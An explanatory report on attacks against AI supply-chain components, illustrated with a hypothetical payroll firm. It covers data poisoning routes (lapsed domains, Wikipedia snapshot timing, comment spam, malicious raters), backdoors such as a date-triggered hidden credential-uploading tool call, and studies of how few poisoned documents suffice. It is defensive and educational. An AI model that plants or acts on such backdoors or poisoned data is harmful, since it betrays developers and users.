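# Attacks on AI components: poisoned data, backdoors, tampered models, API manipulation and model leakage

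## What counts as an attack on an AI component?

An AI component is any part of an AI system that can come from someone else: training data, a model file, an adapter (a small add-on that changes how a model behaves), software, hardware, or a model that another company hosts. An attack on an AI component is a deliberate attempt to tamper with it, copy it without permission, or make it unusable. Supply-chain security deals with a similar problem in ordinary software. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), that field developed around one recurring threat, malicious code that reaches victims through a compromised dependency, build system or distribution channel. AI systems face the same threat because they run on ordinary software. They also contain datasets and trained models, and an attacker can plant harmful behaviour in those without writing any code.

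### One firm and the parts it did not make

Suppose a payroll software firm wants an AI assistant for its programmers. It downloads Mellum 2, a coding model from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Mellum 2 is open-weight, meaning anyone may download the trained model and run it on their own machines. The firm trains the model a little further on solved programming tasks bought from a data vendor, then runs it with open-source software on rented servers. For the hardest jobs, the assistant calls another company's larger model through an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a hosted model and receives replies.

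The firm's own programmers made very little of this. Other people supplied:

- the model file, and the smaller files that travel with it, such as the chat template (a program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads)
- the text and code on which JetBrains trained the model
- the bought set of programming tasks
- the software that loads the model, trains it, runs it and connects it to other tools
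- the servers, their processors, and the drivers and firmware that operate them
- the hosted model, of which the firm sees only the replies

JetBrains in turn relied on strangers. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026), the training data included permissively licensed code from public repositories, web pages from the public archive Common Crawl, rewritten Wikipedia articles and a good deal of synthetic text. Anyone can publish a repository or edit Wikipedia, so the payroll firm's supply chain includes people whom neither it nor JetBrains could name.

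### What training puts into a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Mellum 2 has a vocabulary of 98,304 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities: p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training, and they determine the scores. Mellum 2 has about 12 billion weights and uses 2.5 billion of them to compute any one token.

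Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of learning. The model trains on a huge text collection, and each adjustment of its weights aims to lower −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Mellum 2 trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens in three phases, and the share of code rose from 23% to 42% to 59%. It trained on the raw public code three times, the third time in the last phase, when Kojic and colleagues consider a model most sensitive to data quality. If an attacker had slipped a file into that code, the model would have trained on the file three times, including in the phase when it was probably most open to influence.

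Post-training then makes the model an assistant or an agent. Mellum 2 was first trained on example answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics and coding tasks and a program checks the results. Post-training is usually the shorter stage, but it is growing. JetBrains' *Mellum2.1 Gets to Work* (2026) reports that the October 2026 successor kept the same architecture and went through a summer of reinforcement learning, with millions of runs on a mixture of in-house tasks and open datasets. JetBrains filtered the open datasets because such data often contains broken tests, unverifiable answers, or tasks that are too easy or impossible. These faults are mostly accidental, and a task that someone planted on purpose need not have any of them.

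The payroll firm uses its bought tasks for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. So people outside the firm can influence its assistant at every stage, including the fine-tuning that the firm runs itself.

### Why nobody can read the weights

A programmer who distrusts open-source software can read its source code, where an instruction to send passwords to a stranger would appear on a particular line. A model's weights can't be read this way, because every output results from sums and products over billions of numbers, and a single number contributes to many unrelated behaviours. Someone looking at the weights therefore can't see whether the model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain input or condition, called the trigger, is present.

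For this reason, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reference work *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) warns that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they often can open-source software. They can test the model instead, but they can't test every input. With Mellum 2's vocabulary, there are about 10^50 different inputs of only ten tokens.

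Inspecting the training data is rarely possible either. *Model See, Model Do* (2026) found open training data for two of the 50 best models on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark, both from the StarCoder2 family. The paper classes Mellum 2's smaller predecessor as open-weight but not fully open-data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* gives three structural reasons why conventional defences fall short: AI systems can behave differently from run to run, their parts affect one another's behaviour, and a model can be derived from several others.

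### What an attacker can damage, and from where

Security specialists divide damage into three kinds, and the payroll firm could suffer all of them. Integrity fails when a system does what an attacker wants instead of what its owner intends, for instance when the assistant writes insecure code for one customer. Availability fails when the programmers can't get useful answers in reasonable time. Confidentiality fails when an outsider obtains something secret, such as payroll records, the bought dataset or the fine-tuned weights. Model leakage is any loss of confidentiality for the model itself. JetBrains released the original Mellum 2 publicly, so it cannot leak, but the firm's fine-tuned version and the hosted model can.

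How much an attacker can do depends on their access. Some attackers only supply data, by publishing or altering something that a developer later trains on. Others alter the model itself and offer the tampered copy for download. White-box access usually means having the model's weights, which lets the attacker calculate how each input token affects the output and run as many trials as the budget allows without being monitored. Black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like any customer of a hosted model.

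Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more strictly. Their white-box attacker also knows the training data, and they classify an attacker who has the weights but not the data as gray-box. Under the looser definition, anyone has white-box access to Mellum 2, and an attack developed on the public weights may also work on the payroll firm's version, which started from the same weights.

### How NIST classifies attacks

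The NIST work, whose catalogue number is NIST AI 100-2e2025, classifies an attack along five dimensions:

1. The type of system: predictive AI, such as a spam filter, or generative AI, such as a chatbot.
2. The stage of the life cycle at which the attack takes place, chiefly training or deployment.
3. The attacker's goal.
4. The attacker's capabilities and access.
5. The attacker's knowledge of the system.

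The goals are the three kinds of damage already described, although Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where other security taxonomies use "confidentiality". Their term covers secrets about the model as well as personal data. For generative AI they add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce.

The list for generative AI has four attacker capabilities: control of training data, control of the model, the ability to send queries, and control of resources, meaning the documents and web pages that the model takes in while it works. An attacker can have some control of a model without possessing it, for example when a provider lets customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API. The list for predictive AI also includes control of source code, such as a third-party library that the training program uses. The generative AI list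 omits this, though the payroll firm faces the same danger from its training software.

Each class of attack has a code, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning. The codes are convenient for comparing studies, but the index has gaps. It lists model extraction (recovering a model's weights or abilities from its answers to queries) only under predictive AI, although it also appears in the text and diagram as an attack on generative AI. Under supply-chain attacks, the index lists only model poisoning.

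Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. They intentionally leave ordinary cyberattacks, their largest omission, to older taxonomies. For example, their scheme includes reconstructing a model from thousands of API replies but not logging in with a stolen password and copying the weight file, although the owner may lose more from the second attack.

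### The six parts in the allied guidance

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), guidance for buyers from the Australian Signals Directorate, divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The Directorate, Australia's electronic-intelligence and cyber-security agency, first published it in October 2025. In March 2026, it issued an expanded edition with largely the same structure, together with seven agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most risks come with a question for buyers to ask themselves or their vendors, followed by recommended controls, from file checks to contract terms.

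The agencies list poisoning, exposure of training data and poor-quality data under data. They list malicious code in saved model files, tampering with the weights, malware hidden among the weights, and inputs designed to fool a model under models. The software chapter covers libraries and tools. In 2024, an attacker compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed a program that mined cryptocurrency. The agencies cover infrastructure and hardware together in one short chapter. They say most of the risks mirror those of conventional systems, with some extra exposure through the drivers and firmware of AI processors. The last chapter covers outside providers, whose breaches can affect their customers.

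The guidance is weaker as evidence of how often these attacks happen. The October 2025 edition cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. In the current edition, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer only to "several organisations". The change is sensible because poisoning is, as they say, hard to detect, and a firm can report only the cases it has noticed or thinks it has noticed.

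### Where the schemes part, and where one incident has several names

NIST's scheme starts from the attacker, while the allied guidance starts from what an organization buys. Most of their other differences follow from this. The allied guidance includes biased or low-quality data, which it marks as not an intentional attack, and everyday malware, which NIST's codes barely cover. It matches many of its risks to NIST codes, sometimes oddly. It lists the code for model extraction under the exposure of training data and has no separate entry for theft of the model itself. None of its risks has the code for energy-latency attacks, which make a model slow and expensive to run. A payroll firm that worked only from the allied list could overlook both model theft and energy-latency attacks.

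*Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) uses a different division, with four components (data, models, programs and infrastructure) and roles within each, such as creator, host and user. It also cautions that risks from separate suppliers can interact in ways that are hard to deduce. The University of Oxford's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* argues on similar grounds for analysing whole systems instead of single components. That seems right as an aim, but a firm must list a system's parts before it can analyse the whole. The six-part scheme is better for making that list, while NIST's is better for judging an experiment because it requires the reader to ask what access the attacker had.

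Real weaknesses often don't fit neatly into either scheme. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes what can happen when someone leaves a model server without authentication. An outsider who finds it can use up expensive computing power, copy the models or poison them, and can also run programs if workflow tools on the machine can execute code. This one oversight exposes availability, confidentiality and integrity. NIST's scheme covers the poisoned model but leaves the copied files and the intruder's programs to conventional security. The allied scheme would put all of it under software or infrastructure, or under third-party services if a contractor ran the server.

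The name of an attack can also change as a component moves down the supply chain. If the dataset that the payroll firm bought contains planted examples, the firm is a victim of data poisoning. If it then sells its fine-tuned model to a client, the client has a poisoned model, even though the firm acted in good faith. One attack can also prepare for another. Vassilev and colleagues observe that model extraction is often a step towards attacks that require knowledge of the weights.

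Prompt injection is a separate subject because it leaves every component unchanged. The attacker places instructions in text that the model processes during use. Attacks on the components themselves differ in what the attacker needs to carry them out and in whom they harm.

| Attack class | Access needed | Damage done | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Supplying or altering training data | Integrity, sometimes availability | Developers who train on the data, and their users |
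| Tampering with a model | Altering weights, an adapter or a chat template before the buyer loads them | Mainly integrity | The buyer and the buyer's users |
| Malicious code in model files or tools | Publishing or altering a file or software package | All three, across the whole machine | Anyone who loads the file or installs the package |
| Manipulation through an API | Black-box, sometimes with a fine-tuning service | Integrity, misuse | The provider, its customers, and targets of the misuse |
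| Model extraction | Black-box | Confidentiality | The model's owner |
| Weight theft | A way into the storage or servers that hold the weights | Confidentiality; gives the thief white-box access | The model's owner, and targets of later misuse |
| Making a model slow, costly or useless | Black-box queries, or altering the data or model | Availability | The operator, who pays the bill, and users |

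## How does poisoned data get into a training set?

Data poisoning means placing or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Because outsiders can't directly edit a collection like the one behind Mellum 2, they have to put text where the developer will collect it, and that text then has to survive cleaning. Many studies assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so.

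### Buying a web address that a dataset still lists

Many large image datasets contain no images. Storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures afresh. Split-view poisoning exploits the difference between what the maintainers saw and what a later developer receives:

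1. The maintainers find a harmless picture at an address and add the address and a caption to their list.
2. The owner of the web domain stops paying for it, and the registration lapses.
3. An attacker buys the domain.
4. A developer downloads the dataset, and the attacker's server sends a different picture under the old caption.

Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, by spending $60 a year on lapsed domains. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because compiling the dataset had taken nearly a year and 0.1% of its pictures were by then on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total. The researchers also bought six lapsed domains from each of ten such datasets and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded them. In six months they counted more than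 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack, and found only a domain speculator whose server answered every request with an advertisement.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a file changes at all. After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had none. Checking hashes can also discard usable pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably been resized or re-encoded, and a developer who enforced the check would lose them all.

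Split-view poisoning mainly threatens models trained on images. Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it visits, so if a page's domain later changes owner, the copy already made isn't affected.

### Editing a page just before the snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and offers snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps the vandalised text permanently. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page shortly before the snapshot program reaches it.

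An attacker can predict when a Wikipedia snapshot will copy a given article. When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could note how long the program took to reach an article last time and add that delay to the new start time. Most of these predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes, and roughly 32% of the reversions in the edit history took more than an hour. From these figures, the researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

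The researchers calculated these figures from past edits and changed nothing on Wikipedia. Account blocks and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker far below 6.5%, though someone targeting only a few articles could try repeatedly. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness. One proposed fix is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators make, which would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50% to 90%.

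Poisoning Wikipedia would also affect a smaller share of training data than it once did. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining collection. Nearly all the rest of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl.

### Commenting on other people's pages

An attacker can write on a great many of those pages without owning them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied automated posting in the comment sections of ordinary websites. They split the probability that a poisoned comment reaches the training set into three factors:

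P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured, if injectable) × P(not filtered, if captured)

A page is injectable if it has a place for comments. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4%. A comment is captured if it remains after a program strips out menus and layout to leave plain text. The researchers replaced real comments in saved pages with poison averaging 37.5 words, and 71.9% of the poison was captured. They then ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The last column below shows how many of a million crawled pages would remain.

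| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5%, so about 0.13% of attempted pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) reach the final set. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final set, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in a 2025 experiment, would have to attempt roughly 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013).

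This number includes the 96.6% of pages that have nowhere to comment. An attacker who skipped those pages would need only about 6,300 comments that stay up (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)). The hard part would be getting that many comments posted and kept up, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comment sections accept comments from people without an account, and moderators and spam filters would delete some of the comments that were posted.

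Graf and colleagues didn't measure that loss because they posted nothing on live websites. They simulated the injection, apart from tests on private copies of the blogging software WordPress, which confirmed that a posted comment reaches the extracted text. Their figures also come from a single set of filters and from pages that Common Crawl had already visited, whereas a real attacker would need the crawler to come back. An attacker would have to comment on every suitable page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, which they point out is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The estimate of a few thousand lasting comments is more informative, and an ordinary spam operation could manage that many.

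Advertisements, which also let strangers put content on other people's pages, failed as a route for poisoned data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. When they ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, most advertisements loaded inside sealed frames that the text extractor couldn't read.

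Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on documents that had passed every filter, using GPT-4o-mini to rephrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Random characters meant to make a model produce nonsense survived in 1.2% of documents, and instructions repeated word for word survived in 1.0%. In poison designed to unlock harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content remained in 70%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes most backdoors that depend on an exact string, but it usually preserves opinions because a paraphrase is meant to keep the original meaning.

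### Filters that check form and not truth

A filter that processes billions of pages can use only a little computation on each, so it checks whether a document resembles good writing or working code. Correctness is much harder to check. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anti-AI in the Wild* with Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI set up to send crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. Three annotators read 322 samples and found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 68%.

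The filters used for StarCoder2's open training data accepted the faulty code nearly as often as ordinary code, passing 93.6% of it against 95.0% of unfiltered files from GitHub. Three well-known sets of text filters passed 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the text. They rejected the text because it resembled technical documentation, and one set rejected genuine documentation far more often than this text. The code result assumes that somebody uploads the faulty code to public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers collected their data.

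### Contractors, raters and users

Post-training data reaches the training set by a shorter path. The payroll firm's vendor may pay contractors to write programming tasks with example solutions. If the firm buys 10,000 tasks and a dishonest contractor wrote 2% of them, that contractor has placed 200 examples in a small dataset that the firm chose because it trusted the vendor. A comment spammer would need about 5,000 comments that stay online to get 200 documents through Dolma 3's filters.

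An attacker can poison human preference ratings without writing any training text. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many such ratings to train a reward model, which predicts what people prefer, and then trains the assistant to score well on it. A malicious rater can choose the harmful answer whenever the prompt contains a certain word and rate honestly the rest of the time. The reward model may then learn to score harmful answers highly when the prompt contains that word.

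Zhang and colleagues ran a published set of 2,000 such poisoned preference examples and their clean originals through web-text filters. The pass rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and some filters accepted the poisoned versions more often. Developers can check ratings in other ways, such as giving several people the same pair of answers. This would expose a lone attacker if the shared pairs included the trigger.

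User feedback lets more people use the same route. If a provider trains on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its chatbot, anyone with an account can act as a rater. Each account has little influence, so an attacker would need many accounts or a subject on which few other people give feedback. Because this training happens inside companies, outsiders would rarely hear of a case.

### Poison that passes human inspection

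Careful readers can catch much of this poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues' annotators agreed almost perfectly on which Poison Fountain documents were defective, while six language models given the same instructions did much worse. But the annotators knew they were looking for errors, and some poisoned documents don't contain any.

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes dirty-label poison, in which the attacker attaches a wrong label or answer to an example, from clean-label poison, in which a human checker would judge every example to be correctly labelled. The idea comes from image recognition. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the older research, lists PoisonFrog as a clean-label attack on fine-tuning.

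Suppose the attacker wants a model to mistake one particular photograph of an aeroplane, t, for a frog. They start with a normal photograph of a frog, b, and search for an altered version x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal representation of a picture, the list of numbers it computes just before it classifies the picture. The first term pulls the altered frog's representation towards the aeroplane's. The second keeps the altered picture looking like the original frog to a person, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A human checker sees a frog labelled "frog" and approves it. During fine-tuning, the model learns to classify pictures with this representation as frogs, and the aeroplane's representation is nearly the same. The attacker needs to know f or have a similar network to practise on, which is easy when the victim fine-tunes a public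 model.

An attacker can't change a word by an imperceptible amount, so clean-label poison in text has to work differently. One way is through the choice of examples. A contractor could hand in correct, tested solutions that all use the same obscure library. A reviewer who read them one at a time would approve every one, because the only problem is the pattern across the set. Counting the features that each contractor's examples share might reveal it.

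### Campaigns that reached real training data

The strongest documented case of an adversarial tool's output in a real training set comes from Nepenthes, a tarpit program that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used pretraining dataset, and found one Nepenthes page from early 2025. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second. Tarpits are mainly meant to waste crawlers' time, and a page of gibberish is unlikely to teach a model anything in particular.

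Poison Fountain aims to damage models. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain's feed between January and June 2026. Ten of them were code, and all ten passed StarCoder2's filters. Any developer who uses those crawls could end up training a model on the documents, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

Propaganda networks work on a much larger scale. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024 across a large group of websites. Many researchers think these articles are meant more for AI systems than for human readers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and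 X* (2025) also documented links to the network among Wikipedia's sources.

DFRLab concluded that LLM training data "has already been compromised", a stronger claim than its tests support. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no search tool, the opening sentence of a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The model reproduced the story almost word for word, which is strong evidence that it had trained on the text. But RT is an ordinary news outlet with human readers, and the article shows no sign of having been planted for AI systems. The test couldn't cover most Pravda articles because they are newer than the model's training data. The model failed to reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, a covert Russian campaign, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Meta may have filtered them out,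 or the model may have learned from them without memorising them.

Some developers now remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, describes a filter for Russian state propaganda that covers the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions.

The evidence is better for the influence of openly published state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, concluded from six studies that government control of the press already affects what models say, through their training data. The commercial models they audited gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. The effect may be largest in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as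 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Most of this is propaganda written for human readers that crawlers also collect, so the term "data poisoning" doesn't fit it well. But a government could use the same outlets to poison a model deliberately, and its intention would be very hard to prove.

### Training or live search?

Many reports of "poisoned" chatbots don't involve training data. A chatbot with a search tool can find a false page and repeat it within seconds, without any change to its weights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes an example from the 2026 US midterm elections, in which Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated accusations from a fake video. The video had first appeared on October 20, less than two weeks before the article, so the accusations were almost certainly too new to be in the models' training data.

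The best-known figure about Pravda has the same problem. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, put 13 questions repeatedly to four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of 416 answers. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 8%, nearly always after questions on obscure details that no reputable outlet had covered. They blame these gaps in coverage, which they call data voids, and argue that NewsGuard's 33% includes some answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. Their explanation fits the links well, but the study is weaker evidence about training, because they tested chatbots connected to search engines and could not separate what a model had learned from what it had just looked up.

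How often models repeat propaganda depends heavily on the questions. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, audited five models and also found much less propaganda than earlier small studies had suggested, especially in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose topics with little mainstream coverage, and two models repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of their answers.

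An investigator can show that a text entered a training set by finding it in a released dataset, or by switching off search and getting the model to reproduce a passage too long and distinctive to be a coincidence. A copy in Common Crawl proves only that developers could have used it. The fix also depends on whether the model learned the text in training or found it through search. An operator can block a website from a chatbot's search results the same day, but that doesn't remove text the model has already learned.

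## How much poison does it take, and does it survive later training?

A few thousand lasting comments could put 250 poisoned documents into a pretraining set. Whether that is enough to do harm depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and on how the developer trains it afterwards. Fendley and colleagues measure an attack's efficiency and persistence separately. Efficiency relates the amount of poisoned data to the attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen behaviour appears. Persistence is how well that behaviour survives later changes to the model, such as fine-tuning on clean data. An efficient attack can still fail if post-training removes the behaviour before anyone uses the model.

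### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, called the poison rate. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, set this rate at 0.1% of tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each. They then post-trained the models on clean data to make them chatbots, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

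The researchers tested four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions, or comply with a harmful request. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or believe a false fact, for every user. All except the harmful-request attack had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it still worked at a poison rate of 0.001%.

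If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data, large training sets offer some protection. Mellum 2's training set had 10.6 trillion tokens, so an attacker would have to poison 10.6 billion of them to reach 0.1%. But Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so we can't tell from their results whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters.

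Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using the common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per weight, so larger models got more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

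To test a model, the researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much the perplexity of its output rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity is exp(average of −log p) over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability the model gives each token, so a perplexity of 50 is like guessing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens (about 420,000 of 260 billion) and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Halving or doubling the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

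This backdoor only made a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. It is also easy to learn, since the model only has to produce nonsense. An attacker could use it to make a chatbot useless on pages that contain the trigger, but not to steal payroll records.

They also tested a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. A model adjusts its weights once per batch of training examples, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments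 to learn the behaviour.

### Why clean data dilutes poison so little

More clean text does little to weaken the backdoor, probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger. Training on them improves the model's ordinary writing, which is already good if the model writes nonsense only after the trigger.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 examples with no German words. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.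 Training longer on the 5,000 lists alone didn't have this effect.

Their explanation is a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts the tendency to answer in German as

a × (number task) + b × (name Michael)

where each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Every poisoned example has both features, so the data determine only the sum a + b, and the training procedure's preference for small weights tends to credit the task. The clean examples contain the task without the name and without the tendency to German, which pushes a towards 0 and leaves b to account for the poison. The test questions contain the name but no number task, so only b matters there.

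The lists are an unusual kind of poison, because they pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, and only between copies of the same model. But Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect with old-fashioned bird names and with mislabelled pictures of digits. The payroll firm could therefore test a suspicious batch by training on it alone, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor after mixing the batch with good data. A diluted attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

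*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a partial mathematical explanation for the near-constant number of poisoned examples. It analyses how strong a trigger, α, an attacker needs to backdoor a single artificial neuron when a share π of the training data is poisoned. If the neuron can't learn new features, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2). If it can, α grows only in proportion to π^(−1/4). When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must therefore become 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. This helps to explain why diluting the poison with clean data is a weak defence. However, the required trigger strength still depends on the share in both cases, so the result doesn't explain a truly constant number, and findings for one neuron may not carry over to a language model.

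### Fine-tuning with a few dozen examples, or with 750

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and, through its API, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a separate test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German in more than 80% of triggered trials, at all three dataset sizes. Formulas fitted to these results suggest that the number needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly increases as the dataset grows.

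The developer's settings had a larger effect. The learning rate controls how far each batch moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered it by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for the German switch rose from 20 to 90. An outside attacker would usually have to guess the learning rate.

The dishonest contractor who wrote 200 of the payroll firm's 10,000 tasks could therefore probably plant a simple behaviour. A malicious action might take more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights to make a hidden extra tool call that uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches a certain year. In 161 runs they varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.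 No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when those made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

Near the threshold, chance also affected whether the attack worked. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical. Clean examples kept the backdoor hidden during ordinary use. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the installed backdoors also activated on more than 2% of ordinary requests, where a user might notice them.

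Pallakonda and colleagues take these results to confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share of the data doesn't. But they varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, while Souly and colleagues varied it a hundredfold, so their evidence on this point is weaker. Their more useful finding is that the number needed depends on the behaviour. The contractor's 200 examples would have fallen well short of 750.

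### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues found that further clean training weakened their backdoors. Another 1,700 or more steps of clean pretraining slowly reduced how often Pythia switched to German, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

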